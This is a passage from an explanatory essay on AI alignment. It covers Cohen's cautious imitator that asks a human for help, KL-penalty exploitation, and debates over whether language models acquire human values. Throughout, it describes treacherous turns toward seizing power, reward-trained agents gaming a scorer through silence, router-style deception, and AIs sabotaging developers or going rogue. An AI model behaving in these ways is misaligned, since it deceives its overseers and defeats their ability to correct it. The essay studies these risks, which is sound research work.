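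Plain copying from recordings can do better than the 2010 bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training with the usual logarithmic error can hold the loss to linear growth in T. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a network that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same rule at every step. In one test, they trained an imitator to control a simulated walker, and its gap with the expert did not widen on longer walks after they adjusted the scores for length. But people don't always act the same way in the same situation, and quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable with such experts.

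A language model's own mistakes can also lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them the words one at a time and asked them to keep a running total. Without room to reason before answering, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 words more than half the time. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth word.

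Sinha and colleagues suggest that a system trained to predict text will predict more errors when the text already contains many. If so, the extra mistakes came from imitating text well. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

### An imitator that asks for help

These bounds for imitators assume a task that restarts, as if a driving network got a new car after every crash. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues looked for a guarantee that would hold in a world that never restarts.

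1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a weight for how plausible it is. A candidate gives a probability for every action in every situation.
2. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It ranks the candidates by weight. A candidate counts as serious if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
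4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the person to choose.

In this version of the found wallet example, the owner rule and the exposure rule are the only candidates, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. α is 0.001, and each rule is allowed some inconsistency. The imitator finds a wallet full of cash on an empty street.

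| | Return | Leave | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Exposure rule | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Lowest probability | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.20, so the imitator asks the person 80 per cent of the time. If the person returns the wallet, the weights move to 0.93 and 0.07. After three such answers, the weight of the exposure rule is below 0.001 and the imitator uses the owner rule alone. On a busy street, where both rules favour returning the wallet, it would rarely have asked. The method finds the gap in the record without developers having to know in advance that the owner's loss and the risk of exposure always went together.

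### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the owner rule describes the real person. When the imitator acts alone, it can't keep the wallet more often than the person would, because it uses the lowest probability on a list that includes the person's own. When it asks, the person decides. Its overall chance of keeping the wallet is therefore 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036, compared with 0.02 for the person. In general, an imitator that asks with probability θ is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the person to take any given action. These factors could multiply over a long period, so the guarantee depends on the imitator's questions becoming rare.

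Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the candidate that describes the real person, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The imitator may never stop asking questions. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. At the millionth step, it would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking.

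The main theorem is about bad events. Suppose that some event would happen within t steps with probability P if the person acted throughout. With z = t²s/(27P), the probability that it happens under the imitator is at most

t²s / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³

As P gets smaller, z grows and the limit falls towards zero. The limit applies as long as the real person stays among the serious candidates, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, and the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the person chose it.

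In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the result as a limit on what a planner hidden inside the imitator could accomplish. A candidate might copy the person perfectly until it has a chance to seize power. If the real person is also a serious candidate and would never seize power, the lowest probability any serious candidate assigns to that action is zero. The imitator then asks the person, who declines to seize power, and the treacherous candidate loses weight. Deceptive alignment is therefore no longer a threat to this imitator, but if a thousand candidates each waited for a different moment to depart from the person's behaviour, the imitator might have to ask a thousand questions to eliminate them.

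### A test with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented job at a travel agency. When one of three clients wants a restaurant, an employee answers four yes-or-no questions about what to look for, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible employees, and the imitator had all of them as candidates. Clients quit once it is clear that their restaurants are being chosen with the wrong probabilities. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without a star.

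In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator consulted the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a restaurant in about three of every eight steps, so it consulted the employee on roughly 4 per cent of requests.

The proven limits are much weaker than this performance. The test had 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the candidates started with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The limit on bad events is below 1 only if the employee's own probability of causing them is less than 1 in 10^(10¹⁹), and nothing that could happen in the test was that unlikely. The theorem therefore guarantees here only that the imitator will almost certainly not do what the employee would never do. That is enough to protect the client who insists on Michelin stars, but it gives no useful limit on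 things the employee would do once in a billion years.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the limits scale poorly with α and w. They suggest letting the imitator watch the person for a while before it acts, which would usually raise the weight given to the real person.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate models matches the real person exactly. Suppose every candidate model of the shopkeeper counted profits for ever, instead of over ten years. They would all favour buying every rival shop, so the imitator would buy them without asking. It asks only when its candidates disagree, so it can't detect a mistake that all of them share. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if its best candidate rarely caused disasters, but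 they haven't proved it.

Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the list of serious candidates may exclude the real person, but a smaller α leads to more questions.

The person must stay available too. Even rare questions can slow down a fast machine. A program that acts 100 times as fast as a person, and asks once in every 100 actions, would spend about half its time waiting for answers. The answers are also only as good as the person giving them. If that person would abuse control of the whole world, the imitator might ask them what to do just when such abuse was possible, and then carry it out.

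Nobody can run the exact method on anything like a large language model, because it would have to recalculate the weights of an enormous or infinite list of candidates. Ordinary training produces one network, which is more like a single candidate, with no others whose predictions could differ from its own. The guarantee holds whatever algorithms the candidates use, but only for an imitator that combines them in this way. It doesn't apply to a network just because the network has matched a person's outputs so far.

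### Staying close to a model of a trusted person

When developers train a language model further with rewards, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original predictive model. Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not restrain a capable agent, even if the predictive model is excellent.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

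KL(agent ‖ model) = Σ agent(a) ln(agent(a) / model(a))

which is large when the agent often does things that the model considers unlikely. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the model has no record of this situation and gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. As a prediction of the person, that is very good. An agent that always presses the button is at a distance of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the model, which a typical budget might allow. Its distance from the person is infinite.

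The problem gets worse over time. Cohen and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation has a rival that makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts whatever would earn the most reward. The rival needs only a little more code, to describe the event and the reward and to search for a plan. Past data cannot distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the rival has about a millionth of the original explanation's weight.

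A pure imitator would follow the rival about one time in a million, but an agent trained for reward can do so every time. It waits for the event and then pursues reward for any length of time, with a total penalty of about ln 2²⁰ ≈ 14. The agent incurs most of that penalty when it switches, because afterwards the predictor also predicts that it will keep pursuing reward.

This helps explain how Cohen can defend imitation and still worry about today's language models. Cohen and Hutter thought it cumbersome to suppose that people become perfect planners in a few special contexts. A good predictor therefore assigns that hypothesis very little weight, but reward training can still find and exploit it.

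More human data barely helps, because it affects the theorem's limit only by leaving fewer unprecedented events that can be described briefly. Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out more slowly than any unbounded, computable function grows. They point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous data sets.

### The silent teacher

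Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent started from the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which also played the student. Another program rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation, which it could use at any point.

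The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the program scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. Agents used most of their budget near the start, to establish a pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20, agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit more rewarded replies into the same length. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching better than that of the budget-20 agents 89 per cent of the time.

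With a budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's friendly remarks with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real teachers than from the model of those teachers.

Empty replies were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones with a budget of 10, and more common with a budget of 20, even though the same budget had to cover more text. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average distance per word is small.

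The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theory depends on reward-seeking itself being simple, but the agents' silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the high reward it earned. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The result shows that reward training can exploit a predictor's uncertainty, and the theorem gives a reason to expect more capable agents to exploit it more.

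Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictive model with a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any serious candidate model of the person gives it. If the correct model is among those candidates, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's, and an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. In the button example, the lowest probability is zero, so no finite budget would let the agent press it. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and it would be less capable because it couldn't use methods that no person would consider. Developers might approximate the imitator with a group of separately trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this when a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important possibility.

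### Whether an imitator can keep learning

People keep learning for years, so a system that stopped learning would eventually imitate a person poorly. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth debated what this meant for an alignment plan of Wyeth's that relied on pure imitation being safe.

Byrnes thought the plan faced a dilemma. If developers freeze a network's parameters after training it on human data, it can't master new subjects over months as people do. If they add a separate method of continual learning, the network is no longer a pure imitator, and the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies. Byrnes imagined an agent that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. Once it starts learning by trial and error to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

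Wyeth answered that developers would train the system only to imitate, and that a faithful imitation of a person would also learn the way that person does.

Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that improves at chess by playing against itself. He was confident that a network trained on every stage of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster couldn't go on to improve far beyond any human once its parameters were frozen. Wyeth agreed about current methods but thought a future imitation learner could do it, if it had AlphaZero's chess simulator and played about as many games. Gwern Branwen suggested that a language model could do much the same by writing out possible positions and learning from its own revised estimates. Byrnes didn't dispute this, but pointed out that such a model would be updating its parameters by a method other than imitation.

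Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) develops the point about frozen parameters. In the discussion below it, Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, and which is then given several textbooks on the subject and unlimited space for notes. Byrnes predicts that it would fail on hard questions, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts again for every word it produces. One commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself and build on them later. Nobody had run the experiment. Success by a model trained with rewards wouldn't settle the dispute, since such a model is not a pure imitator.

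Wyeth later described a design that avoids part of the dilemma. Developers would start with a family of learning methods, and imitation training would select the one that best matched how a particular person learns. The system would then use that method to change itself as it worked. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if the family included human learning, but asked why, in that case, developers wouldn't copy one trustworthy person and run a million copies at 100 times normal speed.

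Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since nobody has lived that long. At 100 times normal speed, a copy would go through 1,000 years of experience in ten years. A small error in how it learns could change what it learns next, much as the driving network's first drift to the left affected everything that followed. The cautious imitator deals with such errors by asking the person, but the person would have aged only ten years and might not know what 1,000 years of experience would have taught them.

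## The dispute over language models and the people they predict, 2023 to 2026

The guarantees for imitation learners apply to idealised programs or simple tasks. By 2023, millions of people were using chatbots built on networks that had learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and researchers disagreed about what this training had produced. Some thought such a network must have taken on much of the human mind, while others thought it had learned to predict people by methods quite unlike those of the human mind.

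### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's language models) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picked two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiplied them, which is easy. A network that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is far beyond any human.

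Ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to produce. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, while a network predicting their report has to guess them. Any nonsense word a person makes up counts as human speech, but the network has to predict which one comes next. If it could raise the probability it gives that word from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5, its training error on the word would fall from 10.8 to 1.6. Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction long after a network can write as well as a person.

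Yudkowsky similarly argued that someone who can predict exactly which errors you will make isn't as error-prone as you are. He thought that predicting people is both different from being a person and harder, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

Readers objected that the title makes a claim about what these networks are, while the argument supports only a claim about the task they train on. They also disputed the comparison with "being an actual human", since people don't do that perfectly either. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that the task is harder than matching human performance at it. This is true of almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. So the argument shows that learning from human text doesn't limit a network to human ability, but it establishes much less about the network's method. One reader pointed out that the method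 depends on how different the task is rather than how hard it is.

### The actress and the drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a language model to an excellent actress. She studies the regulars in a bar until she can predict what each will say when drunk, but learning this wouldn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk would make her confuse one regular with another and predict both worse. Similarly, a language model that learns to predict people describing psychedelic trips shouldn't end up in anything like a drugged state, because it might then expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

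People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the same state. A friend can work out how Alice will behave when she is angry by imagining being angry, because both have the same kind of brain. A network starts with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to predict anger by becoming angry.

The argument is convincing about drunkenness, which makes anyone worse at predicting, but less convincing about values. A kind novelist can write a cruel character well, so caring about people needn't spoil predictions of those who don't care. Training for prediction would remove a value that distorted the predictions, for instance by making the network expect every finder to return the wallet, but it wouldn't directly affect a value that made no difference to them. An actress also has wishes of her own offstage, which the analogy brings in but the prediction task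 doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a network trained only on people's kind words. They think its words might move them to tears but would still be a performance. Someone concerned only with safety could accept that and ask whether the network would ever stop acting kindly.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that human data make human concepts more prominent in a network, which makes it more likely to care about something related to them. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they argue that this helps little. Monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the collected works of Shakespeare, but they still won't do it. A probability can rise from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 10⁵⁰ and remain negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares think a network is similarly unlikely to care about people in exactly the right way.

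Unlike a typing monkey, though, training doesn't make its changes at random. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that having human concepts makes a model more likely to develop human-like motives. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes, but a language model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness when post-training begins. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, so having these concepts doesn't guarantee human-like motives.

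### Raising a network like a child

Most children pick up values from the people around them, and perhaps an AI could too. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), Scott Viteri argued that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. Viteri used "nurture" to mean the training data and procedure, and "nature" to mean the computer chips, the type of network and gradient descent.

Viteri's main reason was that only a small range of minds work well. For example, accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same detectors for curves. Viteri thought values are built out of concepts, and so expected them to converge too. Viteri argued that even octopuses that invented language models would have fairly human values, because they would first have needed computers, factories, worldwide supply chains and the large-scale cooperation these require. Viteri still worried that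 an AI might become smart before it became wise, and kill people before it learned to regret it, and therefore thought alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the outcome depends on what the parents are raising. A rock would just sit there, and a chess program that wandered the house until it found a board, then played itself for ten years, would learn a lot about chess and nothing about kindness. Byrnes thought Viteri was unknowingly assuming that the AI already had a human-like nature.

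Viteri had in mind a network trained to predict what comes next, so Byrnes imagined one that watches a family through a camera. When the mother says "How are", it completes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It will predict "I'm hungry" when the people it watches are likely to be hungry, but it won't say so because of any hunger of its own. If engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it. In symbols, if the signal h has no bearing on the next word w once the network has the context x, then

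P(w | x, h) = P(w | x)

and using h cannot reduce the error.

Unlike the camera's view, the imagined complete record would pair each person's hunger with what that person said and did. A network that received those hunger levels as inputs would learn to use them. If engineers then connected the same input to a robot's battery gauge, the robot might ask for food whenever its battery ran low. But it would have learned this from examples, whereas animals eat when they are hungry even if they have never seen another animal eat. Byrnes also pointed out that groups of people with no exposure to language have invented grammatical languages, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language, so something in human brains produces behaviour for which there were no examples.

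Viteri proposed adding actions to the design, and expected the network to make its surroundings easier to predict. Another commenter objected that the simplest way to do that would be to break its own sensors. Viteri then described a "kindergarten" of language models that exchange messages, where a dishonest model would do badly because the others would stop talking to it. Byrnes replied that these models, unlike children, had already learned from internet text, and that the sociopaths Byrnes had known communicated at least as much as anyone else.

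By the end, Viteri agreed that an AI built exactly like a sociopath's brain would grow up to be a sociopath even in a loving family. Viteri narrowed the claim to nurture mattering more above some level of competence, but could not say where that level is. It is probably not the ordinary human level, since plenty of capable people are cruel.

Byrnes's objection applies to networks that would have to develop values from experience, as children do. A language model can instead copy adults who already have values. Byrnes called that a different topic and "not a crazy hypothesis".

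### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

In a chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the example of a child punished for stealing. The child may learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. As with the two wallet rules, both lessons are consistent with every punishment the child received. Most children end up with a real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't.

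In the transcript of Alexander and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky begins his answer with an analogy to animals that grow thicker coats in cold weather. The weather triggers the growth but doesn't contain the instructions for making fur. Growing a thick coat only in the cold takes more inborn machinery than always growing one, and a species without that machinery would just be cold. Yudkowsky thinks that punishment and example likewise make children moral only because human brains have the inborn machinery to respond that way.

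Yudkowsky also estimated how much information those parts could take up. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. If a tenth of it does anything, and a tenth of that wires the brain, then 7.5 megabytes describe the wiring of a brain with 100 trillion connections. That is one bit for every 1.7 million connections, so evolution had to reuse what was already there. Humans already predicted other people by pretending to be them, and a small addition made them feel some of what they imagined others feeling. This is why they wince when a rock lands on someone else's foot. Gradient descent adjusts the connections of a huge network directly, without this limit on information, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to produce empathy in the same way.

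Alexander suggested another way a child might learn the honest rule. A five-year-old's brain tries out both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". The child is bad at judging when it will get caught, so following the second rule keeps leading to punishment. The brain settles on the first rule and keeps it even when the child is old enough to get away with stealing. If so, a learner without inborn morality could acquire a real aversion to stealing, as long as it was trained while still too incompetent to get away with it.

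Yudkowsky granted that a child might learn in this way never to press a red button, but did not accept that this is how children learn not to steal. He cited evidence that people find a logic puzzle easier when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, which psychologists usually explain by an inborn ability to detect cheating. He also cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man". *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, also from the book's online material, repeats that example and adds that human brains are predisposed to learn both cruelty and kindness.

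All this is evidence that people have inborn social machinery, but it doesn't rule out Alexander's route for a network. That route depends on early preferences persisting, and the maze agents that Brown and Young trained kept preferences from their first goal through later training on something else. But those agents were small networks choosing between coloured shapes, and Alexander's route also requires the learner to have been too clumsy to cheat successfully.

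### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless systems

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a broader argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that could build companies or invent new sciences would need a way to find the right actions, since random ones would fail. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI can copy what skilled people do, or it can aim for certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls the second *consequentialism*.

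A powerful search of this kind tends to produce ruthless plans. If the AI's goal is for people to be happy, it may find that drugging them by force is the most likely way to achieve it. If the AI starts with "it's bad to lie", the search turns this into "it's bad to get caught lying", much like the child's second lesson. People also plan ahead to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.

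Byrnes believes that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so they aren't ruthless by default. He rejects Yudkowsky's more pessimistic argument about predictors and is closer to Cohen and Hutter. He thinks the danger comes from what developers will do next. If language models keep depending on imitation, Byrnes expects that they will never get far beyond what people already know and that some other kind of AI will replace them. If developers do get language models to go much further, he expects them to do it by making the models consequentialists. People got from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them training data, and Byrnes thinks the market for AI that can do the same is too large for developers to ignore. David Krueger worried in 2019 that imitation training might produce a dangerous planner by accident, whereas Byrnes expects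 developers to build one deliberately.

One reader answered that developers were already using more and more reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that language models owe their abilities to imitation. If such models go far beyond human work, the argument depends on its second branch, which is open to challenge because a consequentialist that began as an imitation of people might keep human-like goals, including a reluctance to hurt anyone, as people do when they plan.

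Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade as a system learns from its own successes. Another participant suggested renewing it by repeatedly training the system, as it learned, to act as an honest and kind character. Byrnes replied that such training works only because, in human writing, people who describe themselves as honest usually go on to behave honestly. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further a network moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect the word "honest" to have its usual effect. This is a good reason not to rely on the original training forever, but it doesn't show how quickly its influence would fade or whether repeated training could preserve it.

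### People whose brains differ

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect different machinery to lead to different values. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in an online discussion that people also differ in their inductive biases without becoming alien to one another. Pope's example was split-brain patients, who don't have alien values even though surgeons have considerably changed the structure of their brains by cutting the main connection between the two halves. Pope added that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like inductive biases.

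One reply was that any two people are far more alike than a person and a network, so agreement between people is a poor guide to what a network would value. Another was that some people's values differ disastrously from other people's. Split-brain patients are also poor evidence about how a differently built brain would acquire values, because they normally have the operation after acquiring theirs. Pope's point refutes the idea that any difference in inductive bias is fatal, but it doesn't establish how much difference is too much.

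A more confident participant argued that language models aren't alien at all, because brains and language models learn from much the same data, both largely by prediction, and training one network on the outputs of another tends to copy what the first had learned. A critic replied that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would also learn from the same data by prediction, but would represent the world very differently from a person. The first participant answered that such a predictor would predict human text by recreating human minds in full. The critic agreed but said that those minds wouldn't necessarily make the predictor's plans.

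The two disagreed less than they seemed to. The defender of human-like networks accepted that two ideal agents could share exactly the same model of the world and still try to kill each other because they pursued different rewards. The defender claimed that human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a network that learns from it can absorb some of those plans and judgements, and developers can influence which ones by choosing the text.

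### A stock of characters

So far, people in this dispute have assumed that a network has either one set of values or none. In 2022, a writer known as Janus proposed thinking of language models as *simulators*. A program that simulates weather can produce a storm or a calm day without preferring either. On this view, a network trained on text has learned the regularities of writing and can use them to continue a story about a saint or a swindler. The network needn't have any goals itself, even though the characters it produces do. Yudkowsky rejected this description too, arguing that predicting the words a person will invent is mostly a hard problem of inference, which is different from behaving like that person.

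*Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly treats language models as predictive models of the world, and looks for ways to use them safely by giving them text whose likely continuation is desirable. It warns that this approach has potentially fatal problems. The simulator view also leaves unclear what happens when developers train the network further rather than only choosing the text it is given.

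In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a network learns a large stock of characters, or *personas*, during pretraining. It learns them because it has to predict stories in which, for example, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue such a story well, the network must represent what each of them wants and believes. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to.

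Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the response in each training example. In the simplest version of the idea, training updates the probabilities of different characters as a statistician would. If an example shows the Assistant putting a security flaw into a customer's program without being asked, the update might look like this, with invented figures.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
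|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Careless | 8% | 10% | 42% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 53% |

If the customer had asked for a flawed program, all three characters might have written one, so the example would barely change the probabilities. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and why the effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

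In the wallet example, the owner rule and the exposure rule would still fit the record equally well. But a network that selects among characters from human writing has a more human inductive bias than one that selects among all possible rules. Finders who care about the owner are familiar characters in human writing, while characters who want to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe are rare outside stories about AI. Hypocrites are also familiar, however, so this bias does not rule out the exposure rule.

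Claude models sometimes behave as if they were playing a person. One explained a human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". Another, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Stories about AI also affect their behavior. When researchers began a Claude model's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Its post-training probably never rewarded that answer.

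Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. When they strengthen the internal patterns that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human characters, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. In one comparison, fewer than 1 per cent of the features identified were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones.

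However, the model is hard to refute. Language models have made mistakes that no educated person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's lack of ability to portray a competent Assistant, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a character state it wrongly. This explanation is reasonable, but it could account for almost any strange behaviour.

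### What might lie beneath the character

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does. They describe several possibilities for what else might be there.

| View | What lies beneath the Assistant | Is knowing the Assistant's character enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Not always |
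| Actor | Another human-like character, playing the Assistant | Only if it stays faithful to the part |
| Author | A story that may take the Assistant in a bad direction | Not always |
| Shoggoth, a fictional monster | An alien agent with goals of its own | No |

A system with a router could deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest and Alice would never get the question, so someone who examined either character for signs of dishonesty would find none.

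One experiment challenges the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. Researchers wrote a user's message offering the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the user's next word. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers. The pretrained network it was built from typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

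The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected predictions about somebody else's words. An alien agent that had adopted those preferences would explain this, but so would a simulator in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right.

Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to account for most goal-directed behaviour, for a theoretical reason. Post-training is meant to produce conduct that a helpful person might show, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to do this than developing a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which made wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb. But networks trained by reinforcement alone have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human character to adapt, so other kinds of agency are possible. Marks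 and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to give these other kinds more opportunities to develop. They had the impression that their account had not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

If Marks and colleagues are right, there is reason to hope that a network will acquire something like human values, but no guarantee about whose values those will be. They warn that a model might portray an Assistant that resents its treatment and sabotages its developer, since a person in its position might do so. They recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training data.

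### Whether safe motives have to be human

Carlsmith thinks today's methods could plausibly produce AI with strange motives, but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and that a superintelligence would be able to create it. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI reshapes the whole future according to its values, those values may have to be almost exactly right. But he argues that developers needn't build an AI for that purpose, and can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to go *rogue* (to resist shutdown or seize power, for example).

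This aim depends mostly on how the AI judges actions. An AI that wanted as little lying in the world as possible might tell one lie now to prevent five later, while an AI that checks each action and rejects any that involves lying would not. Carlsmith compares the second kind of judgement to sorting pictures of cats. Image classifiers can fail on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, so their concept of a cat is probably somewhat alien, but they are reliable enough for ordinary use. Searching for the most cat-like image possible would require a far more accurate concept.

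Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets, or if its behaviour where they disagree is merely odd. Similarly, Bob and Sally may have slightly different ideas of honesty, and people can still trust both of them. This argument requires less than Cohen and Hutter's reply does, because the AI's outputs only have to avoid catastrophe, not match a person's.

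Carlsmith divides the work into four steps.

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on *safe inputs*, where it has no real chance of going rogue successfully.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the *dangerous inputs* it will meet, where it could go rogue.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

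Strange motives cause trouble mainly at the second and third steps. A strange motive might be an ambition that gives the AI a reason to fake. Even if the AI isn't faking, people will find it harder to predict how an unfamiliar concept applies to a new case. Carlsmith is encouraged by how well current models' good behaviour has carried over to new situations, and complains that pessimists often count the failures as evidence while ignoring the successes.

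One reader answered that these successes are weak evidence, because an AI that cares only about reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control and might well stop once it could. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then test and train it again at its new level before giving it more freedom.

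Carlsmith also accepts that an AI pursuing a difficult long-term goal may look for ways around its own scruples. If it won't lie, it may find a plan that misleads people without technically lying. The AI will override a scruple that has too little weight when the stakes are high, but giving scruples too much weight may make it useless. Human-like scruples would have the same problems.

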